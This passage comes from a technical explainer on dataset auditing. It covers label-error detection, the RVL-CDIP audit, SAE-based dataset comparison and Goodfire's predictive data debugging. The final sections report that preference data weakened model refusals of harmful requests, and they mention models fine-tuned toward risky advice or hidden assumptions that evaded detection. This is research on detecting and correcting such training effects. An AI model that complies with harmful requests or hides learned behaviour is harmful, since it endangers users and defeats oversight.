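Northcutt and colleagues prove that the method can find every error even with imperfect predictions, but the proof assumes that the chance of a mistake depends only on the true class. Under this assumption, a blurry photo of a dog is no more likely to be labelled "cat" than a sharp one. They tested the method on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes, after changing 20% or 40% of the labels to match this assumption. The default version found 84–91% of the wrong labels, and 67–78% of its flags were correct. They also checked 500 flags on real ImageNet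 labels by hand and judged that 58% were genuine problems, including images that fit more than one label.

### Dataset cartography and hard examples

Dataset cartography follows each example through training instead of relying on one final prediction. Swayamdipta, Schwartz and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Cartography*, record the probability that the model gives to the example's label after each epoch, or pass through the data. They then compute the mean, which they call confidence, and the standard deviation, which they call variability:

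$$\hat{\mu}_i = \frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E} p_e(y_i \mid x_i), \qquad \hat{\sigma}_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{E}\sum_{e=1}^{E}\left(p_e(y_i \mid x_i) - \hat{\mu}_i\right)^2}.$$

Here $E$ is the number of epochs and $y_i$ is the label of example $x_i$. An example whose probabilities stay near 0.9 is easy to learn. One with probabilities of 0.2, 0.8, 0.2, 0.8 has a confidence of 0.5 and a variability of 0.3, which makes it ambiguous. One with probabilities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.1, 0.2 has a confidence of 0.15 and a variability of 0.05, which makes it hard to learn. Wrong labels tend to be among the hard-to-learn examples. The method needs only one training run.

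Both detectors measure only how far the model disagrees with the label, so a hard example that the model gets wrong looks like a wrong label. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) shows a photo taken from inside an airplane, looking out over the nose at the runway. The label "airplane" is right, but confident learning flagged it, presumably because few airplane photos look like that. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) also reports that the errors confident learning flags in CIFAR-10 don't match well with those that people recognise.

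Swayamdipta and colleagues flagged low-confidence examples in two language datasets and relabelled a sample without seeing the original labels. In WinoGrande, a set of common-sense puzzles, 67% of the flagged examples were mislabelled or ambiguous, compared with 13% of the others. In SNLI, a set of sentence pairs labelled for whether one sentence follows from the other, the figures were 76% and 4%. Flagged examples are therefore good candidates for review, but deleting every hard example would be a mistake. A model trained on only the hardest third of WinoGrande scored 87.2% on a similar test from another source, compared with 85.6% for a model trained on a random third and 86.0% for one trained on the full dataset.

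Many other detectors use the same signals. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) found that no method was best in every case. The most reliable one averaged the model's probabilities over all epochs, then compared the average for the given label with that for the most likely alternative. Influence scores, which estimate how each training example affects a model's predictions, can also be used to find bad examples.

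### Errors in well-known test sets

Wrong labels in a test set distort the results of every model tested on it. Northcutt and colleagues (2021) ran confident learning on ten popular datasets of images, text and audio, then showed crowdworkers the flagged examples, or only a sample of them for two very large datasets. Five workers saw each example with its given label and the model's suggestion, and the researchers counted the given label as wrong if fewer than three workers supported it.

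Workers confirmed an average of 51% of the flags, which put the average error rate at 3.3% or more. Estimates ranged from 0.15% for MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, to 10.12% for QuickDraw, a set of sketches. For ImageNet, workers confirmed 2,916 of 5,440 flags, which means about 6% of the 50,000 test images had wrong labels.

These are minimums, because nobody had checked the unflagged examples. Experts then reviewed 1,934 flagged and unflagged ImageNet images from nearly every class. They found errors in 41.4% of the flagged images and 16.0% of the unflagged ones. About 89% of all the images were unflagged, so the true error rate may be closer to 20% than 6%. The 20% figure counts images where both suggested labels applied as errors, and these made up more than half of the errors in the unflagged images.

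Correcting the ImageNet labels barely changed the overall ranking of 34 models, but the ranking nearly reversed on only the images with a clear correction. On those images, NASNet, a large model, fell from first under the original labels to 29th under the corrected ones, while the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. Larger models may have learned the labellers' habits along with the task. However, the researchers picked these images using the predictions of another model, ResNet-50, which could favour models that make similar predictions. ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 on the whole test set only if such images made up about 9% of it, instead of 2.9%.

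### The RVL-CDIP audit

RVL-CDIP is the standard benchmark for sorting scanned documents by type. Its 400,000 pages come from files that tobacco companies released through litigation, and are divided into 16 categories, such as letter, memo and invoice. The best reported accuracy is 98.8%. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (Larson and Leach, 2026) reports a review of every label.

The dataset's creators had never defined the categories, so the auditors had to write definitions before they could call a label wrong. They read 1,000 training documents from each category to decide between overlapping categories. Checks, for example, made up 8.8% of the budget documents and 3.8% of the invoices, so the auditors assigned checks to budget. Seven undergraduate volunteers then spent about two years reviewing the pages. The project lead reviewed every label they rejected or were unsure about, and a sample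 of those they accepted. On 1,500 pages, agreement between reviewers was 0.74 on Fleiss's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

About 10.5% of the labels were wrong. No category fitted 5.17% of the pages, a different category was correct for 3.84%, and more than one applied to 1.49%. The error rate was 31.3% for letters and 1.5% for resumes. Of the 3,878 letters that the auditors moved to another category, 83.9% became memos. These figures depend on the auditors' own definitions, and the auditors acknowledge that the boundary between letters and memos is often unclear.

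The completed review made it possible to test confident learning against real errors. Larson and Leach applied it to the 40,000 test pages, using eleven models trained on the original labels:

| Measure on the test pages | Result |
|---|---|
| Labels the review found wrong or could not settle | 11.8% |
| Labels confident learning estimated to be wrong | 2.0–6.0% |
| Share of its flags that were correct | 39.7–57.1% |
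| Share of the wrong labels it found | 10.5–22.8% |

The most accurate model, LayoutLMv3, found the fewest errors. Even the crude rule of flagging every disagreement did better, finding 23.5–38.4%.

Larson and Leach explain that the errors are frequent and systematic, so a model trained on them learns to repeat them with confidence. One kind of page reads "IMAGE NOT AVAILABLE ONLINE" and belongs in no category, but most copies are labelled "advertisement". All 45 classifiers that the auditors trained on the original labels predicted "advertisement" for every such page in the test set. Cross-validation wouldn't help find this mistake, because each part of the data would contain it. On test pages whose labels the auditors had corrected, LayoutLMv3 predicted the old label 75.8% of the time and the correct one 15.7% of the time.

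The failure seems to depend more on whether the model can recognise which examples are mislabelled than on how common wrong labels are. In one of the CIFAR-10 tests, 40% of the labels were wrong and more than half of the errors involved six pairs of classes, yet confident learning found 84% of the errors. *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026) reports that it estimated an error rate of 34.7% on a version of CIFAR-100 where the true rate was 41.3%.

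Suppose labellers mislabel a random 30% of memos as letters. A well-calibrated model gives every memo a probability of about 0.7 of being a memo, whatever its label. That is also the threshold for memos, so the method can still catch the mislabelled ones. If the labellers instead mislabel only the memos on one company's letterhead, the model learns to label anything on that letterhead a letter, so the method has nothing to flag.

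RVL-CDIP contains such cues. Identification codes added during the litigation appear on 92% of the documents, and a classifier that uses only the codes is 69% accurate. When the auditors erased the codes, image models' agreement with the original labels fell by 11.6–18.3 points on pages with uncorrectable or uncertain labels, but by only 2.2–3.6 points on the rest. The models had been using the codes to reproduce labels that the pages' content didn't support. Near-copies of test pages in the training set may also have helped them reproduce these labels.

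A high score on this benchmark therefore comes partly from reproducing its wrong labels. A model that is 98.8% accurate on the original labels must be reproducing most of the wrong ones. LayoutLMv3 was 83.7% accurate on 1,002 pages from other sources. Retraining it on corrected labels, without the pages the auditors couldn't correct, raised that to 97.2%. Almost all of the gain came from handwritten pages.

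### Setting a review budget and planting errors

To set a budget, a developer needs a rough estimate of how many labels are wrong. The detector's own count can be far too low, as it was for RVL-CDIP, so it is safer to review a random sample. If people check 1,000 random labels and find 100 wrong, the estimated error rate is 10%, give or take about 1.9 percentage points at 95% confidence. An earlier sample of 16,000 RVL-CDIP training pages gave a rate of 8.1%, not counting pages with several valid labels. This was much closer than confident learning's estimate to the 8.97% found in the full review.

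Reviewers' time is the other constraint. Experts in the ImageNet study spent an average of 67 seconds on each image, compared with 5 seconds for crowdworkers. At the experts' speed, checking 1,000 labels would take one person nearly 19 hours.

The rest of the budget is best spent on the detector's ranked list. Pickler and colleagues compare detectors by having each flag as many examples as the dataset has errors. With 50,000 labels and a 10% error rate, that means 5,000 reviews, in which a perfect detector would find every error. On the RVL-CDIP test set, it means 4,719 reviews, of which 34.5–40.0% would turn up a wrong label, about three times as many as a random selection would find. Reviewers can work down the list in batches and stop when a batch's error rate is no higher than the random sample's.

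Developers can measure a detector's recall, the share of wrong labels it flags, by planting errors. They change some labels that people have confirmed, retrain the model from scratch and count how many of the changed labels the detector flags. Measuring precision takes more work because a flag on an unchanged label may mark a real error, so people have to check a sample of those flags.

When a developer tests a tool by planting wrong labels, the result depends heavily on which errors they plant. Swayamdipta and colleagues changed 1% of WinoGrande's labels, choosing only easy examples to avoid labels that might already be wrong. A simple classifier based on confidence then separated changed from unchanged labels perfectly in a test, but a third of the labels it flagged in the original data were correct. A better test also includes hard examples and a consistent mistake, such as labelling every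 memo with a certain letterhead as a letter.

If the detector finds the random changes but misses the letterhead memos, people will have to read whole categories. A model that never trained on the dataset can't have learned the dataset's mistakes, but it may make too many of its own. The best one Larson and Leach tried disagreed with 27.9% of the original test labels. Even if it had caught every wrong label, more than half of its flags would have been false alarms.

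## Describing a dataset by topic, style and concept

Label-error detectors need labels to check, and most training text has none. A developer who wants to know how much of a corpus is legal writing, or whether one set of answers is more apologetic than another, first has to label the texts. Nobody can read billions of them, so developers use automatic methods, of which there are four main kinds:

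| Method | What it produces | What it needs | Where it tends to fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clustering embeddings | Groups of similar texts | An embedding model | It groups by topic even when the user wants tone or style |
| Asking a language model | Any label the user can describe | A model call for every text or batch | High cost, sensitivity to the prompt, missed rare patterns |
| Reading SAE features | A yes or no for tens of thousands of properties at once | A language model and an SAE trained on its activations | Wrong feature labels, properties that have no feature |
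| Training an annotator | Labels from a fixed list | Millions of labelled examples, usually from a language model | Anything outside the list |

### Clustering and language-model labels

Clustering lets a developer group texts without choosing labels first. In k-means, a common method, a program picks $k$ centres among the embeddings, assigns each text to the nearest centre, and moves each centre to the average of its texts' embeddings. It repeats the last two steps until the groups stop changing. A person or a language model then reads some texts from each group and names the group.

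Clustering texts by their embeddings takes little compute, but the embedding determines which texts count as similar, and this similarity usually reflects topic. Jiang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*, clustered 1,000 solutions to school maths problems to look for different styles of reasoning. Ordinary embeddings grouped the solutions by whether the problem was about time, money or counting objects. Embeddings from a model that accepts instructions gave much the same groups, even when the model was told to represent the reasoning style.

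A language model can label reasoning style if the prompt describes it. But labeling a large corpus takes many calls, and rewording the prompt can change the answers. The developer also has to know what to ask about. To find an unexpected pattern, the model has to detect something that recurs across thousands of texts, which are too many for one prompt. Developers therefore ask it about small batches and combine the answers, but this can miss rare patterns.

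### From SAE features to an embedding

Jiang and colleagues use a sparse autoencoder to build embeddings in which each number has a description in words:

1. Run each document through a "reader" model. They used Llama 3.3 70B, with an SAE that the company Goodfire had trained on its activations. The reader doesn't have to be the model that wrote the text, so one reader can serve for any dataset.
2. Record every feature's value at every token and keep the maximum for each feature. If a feature for dogs has values of 0, 2.1 and 0.3 on a three-token document, the document's value is 2.1. The result is one list of 65,536 numbers per document.
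3. Label the features. A language model sees ten phrases that activate a feature and ten that don't, and describes the difference. The team reused 61,521 existing labels and rewrote some of them.
4. To count documents, turn each number into a yes or no.

Taking the maximum makes one sarcastic sentence count as much as a sarcastic essay. It also gives a long document more chances to activate any given feature, so comparing a set of long texts with a set of short ones can be misleading.

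### Comparing two datasets

To compare datasets A and B, the developer computes the share of documents in which each feature is active and subtracts:

$$d_i = \frac{n_i^A}{N_A} - \frac{n_i^B}{N_B},$$

where $n_i^A$ is the number of documents in A that activate feature $i$ and $N_A$ is the total number in A. Suppose two chatbots each answer the same 500 prompts. The last column of this invented example gives the difference after a language-model judge has read every answer and looked for the property itself:

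| Feature label | Chatbot A | Chatbot B | Difference | Judge's difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offers further help | 210 (42%) | 60 (12%) | +30 points | +28 points |
| Sarcastic remarks | 110 (22%) | 35 (7%) | +15 points | +1 point |
| Legal terms | 25 (5%) | 20 (4%) | +1 point | Not checked |

The first difference is real. The second is probably a labelling mistake, and reading the answers might show that the feature responds to exclamation marks. The third is within the margin of error, which is about 2.6 points either way. With more than two datasets, the method subtracts the highest share among the others, so if a third chatbot offered further help in 35% of its answers, A's lead would shrink to 7 points.

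Testing so many features at once can also produce false positives. Even if A and B were really identical, up to about 3,000 of 61,521 features could pass a 5% significance test by chance. The developer therefore has to confirm differences on documents that weren't used to find them.

Jiang and colleagues take the 200 features with the largest differences, relabel them using the texts at hand, and have a language model condense them into at most ten hypotheses. A judge then checks each hypothesis against every response. The researchers tested the first step, ranking features by difference, on two collections with known answers: film descriptions sorted by genre, and chatbot answers rewritten in different tones. GPT-5 scored the top five features from 0 (unrelated to the true difference) to 1 (the same), and the average was 0.75 for genres and 0.80 for tones. When GPT-5 instead received both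 datasets and described the main difference in a sentence, its descriptions scored 0.90 and 0.78, so the SAE has no advantage on differences this obvious.

The SAE did better when the team compared Grok-4, GPT-OSS-120B and Gemini 2.5 Pro with other leading models. Its hypotheses described larger differences on average and were confirmed more often when checked than those from two methods that used only language models. The largest difference for Grok-4 was that it offered further help 46.3 percentage points more often than the next model, GPT-5. One of the language-model methods found almost the same difference, 46.1 points.

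The comparison across many models took 3.5 million tokens with the SAE and 25.3 and 27.5 million with the other two methods. In comparisons of two models or two prompts, the other methods used about twice as many tokens as the SAE. The paper's claim that the SAE costs two to eight times less is based on these counts. Token counts aren't prices, though, and a 70-billion-parameter reader model processed most of the SAE's tokens in the comparison across many models. The SAE saves the most when the same texts appear in several comparisons, because the developer can reuse their embeddings.

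In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) ran a fuller comparison using an improved language-model method. They generated hypotheses from 1,000 real user prompts and tested them on 500 others. The language-model and SAE methods were about equally good at predicting which model would show a behaviour, but they described different things. Given two versions of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, the language-model method found that the newer one used more tables, while the SAE method found more pipe and hyphen characters, which form tables in raw text. On a model fine-tuned to give risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the language-model method detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

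The case for using an SAE therefore rests more on cost and fine detail than on accuracy. A developer with two small datasets could start with a language model and add an SAE to look for specific words and formatting. SAEs can also be used on images, and *LatentDiff* (2026) uses one to compare datasets of millions of images.

### Finding properties that occur together

A dataset can also contain an odd pairing, such as French examples that all use emojis. A model trained on it might learn to add emojis whenever it writes French. To look for such pairings, Jiang and colleagues compute the normalised pointwise mutual information of every pair of features:

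$$\text{NPMI}(i,j) = \frac{\log \dfrac{P(i,j)}{P(i)\,P(j)}}{-\log P(i,j)}.$$

$P(i)$ is the share of documents that activate feature $i$, and $P(i,j)$ is the share that activate both. NPMI is 0 if the features are independent and 1 if they always appear together. Suppose that out of 1,000 documents, 10 are in Croatian, 20 contain emojis and 9 have both. If the features were independent, we would expect 0.2 documents to have both, so the pair is 45 times as common as expected, and its NPMI is 0.81.

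Most pairs with a high NPMI are obvious, such as "dog" and "pet". The method removes these by embedding the feature labels and keeping only pairs whose labels are dissimilar. The remaining pairs are candidates for someone to read.

The team tested this by planting ten texts with an unusual pairing among 990 texts from The Pile. The planted texts included Croatian full of emojis, slang-filled explanations of baseball, and conservative economic opinions in an academic tone. The SAE's candidates included pairs matching each of these. A language model that read the same texts in ten different orders found the pairings in some orders and missed them in others. The team also tried a larger collection, which the language model read in ten batches. With 1% of the texts planted, it noticed the pairing of baseball and slang in all ten batches but the pairing of Croatian and emojis in only one.

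This is good evidence that the SAE can detect a pattern in 1% of a dataset, but weaker evidence that a user would spot it, since the researchers knew which keywords to look for in the list. The result also depends on the SAE. One with about 16,000 features, trained on the much smaller Gemma 2 2B, recovered none of the pairings and had no feature with "Croatian" or "Slavic" in its label. A 65,000-feature SAE on the same model recovered some, but with much more noise.

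The method also found a pairing that nobody had planted and that the language-model method missed. Tulu 3 is an open model fine-tuned from Llama 3.1 8B on a public set of prompts and responses. In a sample of 10,000 of these, features for maths, lists and mathematical notation in the prompt co-occurred with a feature for "hope" in the response, because many answers to maths problems included the phrase "I hope it is correct". The phrase came from a formatting instruction given to the model that wrote the answers.

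The team then wrote new prompts that varied the suspected triggers one at a time. Tulu 3 used the phrase most when a problem had several parts and involved a character. The same pattern appeared in some coding questions, although it was originally found in maths. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, which starts from the same base model but has different post-training, never used the phrase. Without a retraining test, this doesn't quite prove that those examples taught Tulu 3 the phrase, but another explanation is hard to think of. Other methods try to predict such effects before training begins.

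### Grouping and searching by a chosen property

Every number in an SAE embedding has a label, so a user can discard the irrelevant ones. To group the maths solutions by style, Jiang and colleagues kept only the 500 features whose labels were closest to "step by step reasoning". They then clustered the solutions by how many active features each pair shared. Solutions in one group used words like "first" and "then", those in another used "so" and "since", and those in a third went straight to the calculation. The groups were somewhat hard to tell apart. A language model given only the cluster descriptions assigned 55% to 75% of the solutions to the right group.

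Search works in a similar way. The program finds features whose labels resemble the query, optionally reranks them with a language model, and scores each document by a weighted sum of those features' values. For the query "model stuck in repetitive loop", ordinary embeddings returned a text about a chatbot's corrupted memory, while the SAE search returned a text that repeated "de la peur" over and over.

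Search with ordinary embeddings improves when a language model first expands the query into example phrases. Across six collections of 10,000 texts, the SAE clearly beat this improved method on chatbot responses, reasoning traces and short stories, roughly tied with it on The Pile and biology abstracts, and lost on user prompts. The SAE did badly when the closest label didn't quite match the query. For example, a search for stories with a robot or AI character relied on a feature for AI as a technology, and scored less than half as high as the embedding method. Combining the two rankings beat either one alone on five of the six collections.

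### Atlas, a dedicated annotator

An SAE's features are whatever its training happens to produce. Madsen and colleagues wanted a fixed list of concepts that people would recognise, so that they could label the training data for an interpretable language model. They built a system called Atlas in five stages:

1. They sampled 6.6 million documents of web text, academic writing, maths, code, and questions and answers, and split them into 44 million chunks of a few sentences each. A long document often covers several unrelated ideas, which a single set of labels would blur.
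2. A language model, Mistral Small 3.1, wrote 10–15 free-form tags for each chunk, covering such things as topic, purpose and tone. This gave about 500 million tags, 14 million of them distinct. The team chose this model for its reliability, because badly formatted answers for just 1% of the chunks would have made nearly half a million annotations unusable.
3. They embedded the tags and grouped them into 80,000 clusters with k-means, so that "missing pet" and "missing dog" would end up together. A language model rated how well the tags in each cluster belonged together, and the team dropped about 17,000 clusters.
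4. A language model named the remaining clusters, and the team merged near-duplicates in several rounds. This left about 33,600 concepts. Short fixed lists for tone, demographic references and alignment-related topics brought the total to 33,732.
5. They trained a small annotator on 2.3 million labelled chunks and ran it over the full corpus of about 11 billion chunks.

The labels became less relevant at each step. On a scale from 1 to 5, a language-model judge gave the original tags an average relevance of 3.62, the concepts that replaced them 3.50, and the annotator's labels on new text 2.94. The team counts a 2 as a success, although that score means only that the concept is at least minimally present. These labels can still be useful for measuring how common a subject is across a corpus, but one label on one chunk is weak evidence that the Chunk contains the concept. A missing label is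 even weaker evidence that the concept is absent, because the annotator trained only on examples of what each chunk contained, not on confirmed absences.

A language model can also give a fluent name to a cluster that means nothing, so Madsen and colleagues tested the concepts on people. For each concept they listed the words with the highest lift,

$$\text{lift}(w,c) = \frac{P(w \mid c)}{P(w)},$$

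which is how much more common a word $w$ is in chunks labelled with concept $c$ than in chunks overall. If "goalkeeper" appears in 20% of the chunks for one concept and 0.1% of all chunks, its lift is 200.

Nine people first saw only the word lists for 100 concepts. They wrote a name for each list they were given and rated whether the words formed a recognisable concept. They found a clear concept in 55% of 303 responses, a borderline one in 27%, and mostly noise in 17%. In the second phase, eight people rated how well various names fitted the lists for 34 concepts, without knowing where the names came from:

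| Source of the name | Average fit (1–5) |
|---|---|
| Atlas | 3.98 |
| Another person, from the same word list | 3.50 |
| A different concept with a similar name | 2.72 |
| A nearby concept in the subject classification | 2.08 |

For these 34 concepts, the names in Atlas are therefore at least as good as names people write from the same words. But these are only about 0.1% of the library, and in nearly half the responses in the first phase, people found no clear concept. The study also compared names with word lists, so it doesn't show how often the annotator applies a concept to the right text.

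### Whether unstable features undermine the results

The main objection to using SAEs is that many of their features change from one training run to the next. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, found that only 30% of the features in a 131,000-feature SAE for Llama 3 8B matched between runs. A dataset comparison that depends on which features happened to form could therefore have a different result with another SAE.

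However, the features that vary seem to matter less. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature from one run reappeared in about 75% of the others on average. Most features reappeared in nearly every run, and a smaller group almost never did. Removing stable features damaged the SAE's reconstructions much more than removing unstable ones, even when the researchers removed four times as many unstable features because those were active less often. The unstable features mostly responded to rare fragments of words, capital letters or punctuation.

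The stability of the features also depends on how the SAE is built and trained. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained SAEs of different sizes for two text-embedding models. About 70% of the features in a 4,000-feature SAE had matches in every larger one, up to 131,000 features. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared SAEs trained on small amounts of data with one trained on 500 million tokens. For one design, only 2% of the features closely matched those of the full SAE after 5 million tokens and 29% after 50 million, although reconstruction was already almost as good. Good reconstruction therefore doesn't guarantee that another run would produce the same features.

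In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) tested four SAE designs on artificial activations built from 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. Three designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. Nearly all the recovered features were among the most common. Yet all four designs accounted for about 71% of the variation in the activations, which would look like a good result to someone who didn't know the true features.

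They also trained SAEs on real language models while forcing each feature's direction to stay close to its random starting value. These did nearly as well as normal SAEs on standard tests:

| Test | Partly random SAE | Normal SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a written label predicts when a feature is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Whether a single feature can identify a given concept | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Whether editing features changes one fact and leaves others alone | 0.73 | 0.72 |

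This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to know which features a model really uses. To describe data, a feature only has to be active on the right texts, and a direction that started out random can do that. Jiang and colleagues checked their features against known tones, genres and planted texts, and most of those checks succeeded. But they compared the SAE with language models and ordinary embeddings, not with a partly random SAE, which might have done nearly as well.

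The low recovery of rare features matters more here. Someone inspecting a dataset is often looking for something rare, and, as the missing Croatian feature shows, they may not be able to tell that an SAE has no feature for it. They can check anything the SAE finds against the texts, but finding nothing is weak evidence of absence, especially with a single small SAE. Running a second SAE, preferably a larger one on a different reader, improves the chance of catching what the first one missed.

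### Catching wrong labels and verifying a finding

People can usually spot a wrong feature label by reading the texts that activate the feature, with the active tokens highlighted. In the comparison of film genres, one of the top features for musicals was labeled as being about constructing a creative scenario, which has little to do with musicals. Labels may also be wrong when two features are surprisingly correlated and both are active on the same word. Jiang and colleagues found that such pairs often have poor labels and refer to one concept, so they filter them out.

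To measure how bad a label is, a developer can have a judge read a sample of documents and compare its answers with the feature's. Suppose a feature labelled "apologies" is active in 100 responses and the judge confirms 60 of them, but finds 80 apologetic responses in total. The label's precision is 60% and its recall is 75%. The F1 score, which combines the two, is

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 0.60 \times 0.75}{0.60 + 0.75} \approx 0.67.$$

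Low precision suggests that the label is wrong or too narrow. Low recall often means that another feature has absorbed some of the cases, so the feature's count understates how common the property is. Writing new labels from the dataset under study can help, since a feature may respond to different things in chat logs than in biology abstracts.

Once the label looks right, the developer should restate the finding so that someone can check it without the SAE, then count matches in new documents. Searching for a simple pattern is best where it applies. Kempf and colleagues confirmed the finding about tables by searching for table formatting, which had risen from 0.7% to 13.9% of responses. For tone or reasoning style, a language-model judge has to count the matches, and people should check a sample of its decisions. If the claim is that a model has learned something from the data, the developer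 should then test the model on new prompts, as with Tulu 3.

Both methods can miss a difference that rarely appears in the text. Kempf and colleagues also tried them on a model fine-tuned to assume that the user is female. Neither method revealed this, because the model almost never expressed the assumption in its answers to ordinary prompts. Prompts that invite the model to guess who it is talking to would have been more likely to expose it.

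## Predicting what a model will learn from a dataset before training

A description of a dataset doesn't show which of the dataset's properties a model will learn. Developers usually find out by training the model and testing it, which is slow and reveals only the behaviours they thought to test for. Several new methods try to predict what the model will learn by running the data through it before training.

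The most ambitious tool is predictive data debugging, which the interpretability company Goodfire introduced in June 2026 for preference datasets and sells as part of Silico, its platform for model developers. The announcement, *Predictive Data Debugging*, makes stronger claims than the company's research paper supports.

### How predictive data debugging works

In that paper, Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues (2026), *Anatomy of Post-Training*, the main test case is Dolci, the preference dataset that the research institute Ai2 built for its Olmo 3 models. Dolci contains 259,922 pairs of answers. The researchers took Llama 3.1 8B after supervised fine-tuning but before preference training, trained an SAE with about 65,000 features on its activations, and followed these steps:

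1. They ran the chosen and rejected answers through the model and recorded how often each feature was active in each answer.
2. They grouped features that tend to be active in the same texts, because a large SAE often splits one behaviour across many features. This gave 814 groups.
3. They grouped the pairs by subject, using the features active in either answer, which gave 512 groups. This step ignores which answer was chosen. Otherwise, the groups would already contain the pattern that the next steps look for.
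4. For each pair, a feature scored +1 if it was active on more than 1% of the tokens in the chosen answer only, −1 if this was true of the rejected answer only, and 0 otherwise. They averaged these scores over each feature group.
5. They compared the average score inside each group of pairs with the average everywhere else:

$$\Delta = \bar{u}_{\text{inside}} - \bar{u}_{\text{outside}}.$$

6. They repeated the calculation on two halves of the data and kept only results with the same sign in both. A language model then described the groups, and people read examples from them.

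A positive $\Delta$ means that training is predicted to make the behaviour more common in that context, and a negative $\Delta$ means that training is predicted to make it less common. The subtraction matters because chosen answers may be longer than rejected ones throughout a dataset, which makes many features look preferred.

Suppose a dataset has 10,000 pairs, of which 400 involve harmful requests presented as fiction. In this invented example, one feature is active when an answer declines a request:

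| Pairs | Active in chosen answer only | Active in rejected answer only | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests presented as fiction (400) | 20 (5%) | 180 (45%) | −0.40 |
| All other pairs (9,600) | 960 (10%) | 480 (5%) | +0.05 |

Over the whole dataset, the feature favours the chosen answer in 980 pairs and the rejected answer in 660, so from a simple count one would expect the model to refuse slightly more often. But for requests presented as fiction, $\Delta$ is −0.45, so the forecast is that the model will refuse them less often. If the two halves give −0.43 and −0.47, the result passes the check.

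The method can also group examples by the features of their prompts alone. This helps separate refusals of dangerous requests, which a developer may want, from refusals of harmless ones.

The 814 feature groups and 512 groups of pairs give more than 400,000 combinations to rank. Requiring the same sign in both halves is a weak filter, since pure noise would pass it half the time. Bhalla and colleagues therefore rank results by the smaller of the two effects. Goodfire has published a viewer for the Dolci results, which includes a warning not to read its significance scores as literal probabilities.

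### Filtering the data or changing the training signal

Once developers find an unwanted lesson, they can remove the pairs that teach it or keep the pairs and change what the model learns from them. The experiments used a form of preference tuning called direct preference optimisation (DPO). One way to change the signal, called reward shaping, adds a term to the DPO loss for each pair:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,\Delta_\theta + \lambda\,(s^+ - s^-)\big).$$

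Here $\Delta_\theta$ measures how far training has moved the model towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one, and $\beta$ sets its scale. The function $\sigma$ turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The scores $s^+$ and $s^-$ measure how strongly the chosen and rejected answers show the unwanted trait, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the correction. With $\lambda = 0$, this is ordinary DPO.

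At the start of training, $\Delta_\theta$ is zero and ordinary DPO pushes on every pair with strength 0.5. If the chosen answer is much more flattering than the rejected one and the added term equals 2, the push falls to 0.12, because flattery already accounts for the preference. If the chosen answer is less flattering and the term equals −2, the push rises to 0.88, so reward shaping can teach the opposite of a trait as well as block it.

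Two other methods work on a similar principle. Inoculation prompting adds an instruction such as "use a lot of emojis" during training, so that the instruction can account for the emojis and the model doesn't learn to use them everywhere. Activation steering adds the trait's direction to the model's activations during training.

### What the R² of 0.9 measures

Goodfire's main result is that its forecasts accounted for 90% of the variation across feature groups in how much the model changed during training (R² = 0.9). Bhalla and colleagues sampled the model's answers to Dolci prompts before and after DPO, measured how much each feature group had changed, and compared these changes with the differences between chosen and rejected answers in the dataset.

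This is a strong result, but it doesn't mean that the method predicts 90% of new behaviours. The same SAE measured both the forecast and the outcome, so a behaviour with no matching feature would be missing from both. The prompts also came from the training dataset, and users may ask very different questions. Some agreement is also expected because DPO trains the model to prefer the chosen answers. The researchers don't report how well a language model could do by reading a sample of pairs, which would be a useful comparison.

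Forecasts based on prompt groups did worse, with an R² of 0.58. Many of these groups each make up only about 0.1% of Dolci, or 260 pairs, which may be too few to change the model noticeably. The most surprising findings came from these less accurate forecasts.

### Weakened refusals

The feature comparison suggested that Dolci teaches models to comply with unsafe requests, and tests after training confirmed it. Each cell in this table gives the share of harmful responses on safety tests, followed by the share of harmless requests that the model answered:

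| Model | Before DPO | Ordinary DPO | DPO after removing 5% of pairs | DPO with reward shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 15.7% / 88.8% | 21.7% / 98.8% | 15.6% / 96.0% | 4.0% / 84.4% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 12.0% / 89.6% | 13.2% / 98.0% | 5.8% / 93.2% | 1.4% / 80.4% |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 9.0% / 90.0% | 14.3% / 100% | 5.1% / 97.6% | 3.4% / 96.4% |
| Tulu 3 70B | 7.4% / 88.4% | 19.7% / 97.6% | 5.0% / 94.0% | 0.3% / 85.6% |

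The Tulu model was trained on its own preference dataset, so the problem isn't unique to Dolci. DPO seems to have made all four models more compliant in general, which is good for harmless requests and bad for harmful ones.

Retraining without 5% of the pairs gives good evidence that those pairs weakened the refusals. In the removed pairs, the chosen answer complied and the rejected one refused. The researchers used the SAE to decide where to look, but they selected the pairs with a tool built specifically for refusals. This was a refusal direction computed from the model's activations on harmful and harmless prompts. The results are for the best setting of each method, so they are probably somewhat better than a developer should expect.

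Goodfire says that training on the debugged data improves both safety and performance, which is true compared with the models before DPO. Compared with ordinary DPO, however, removing the pairs lowered accuracy on reasoning tests by up to one percentage point in three of the four models, and all four refused more harmless requests. The safety gains may well be worth these drawbacks.

Ai2 (2026) says more cautiously that Goodfire traced "part of" the regression to Dolci examples that favour compliance. But Ai2 doesn't report repeating the experiments, and it has its own reason to publicise them, since they show the value of its open data.

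### Invented links, physics flattery and fan fiction

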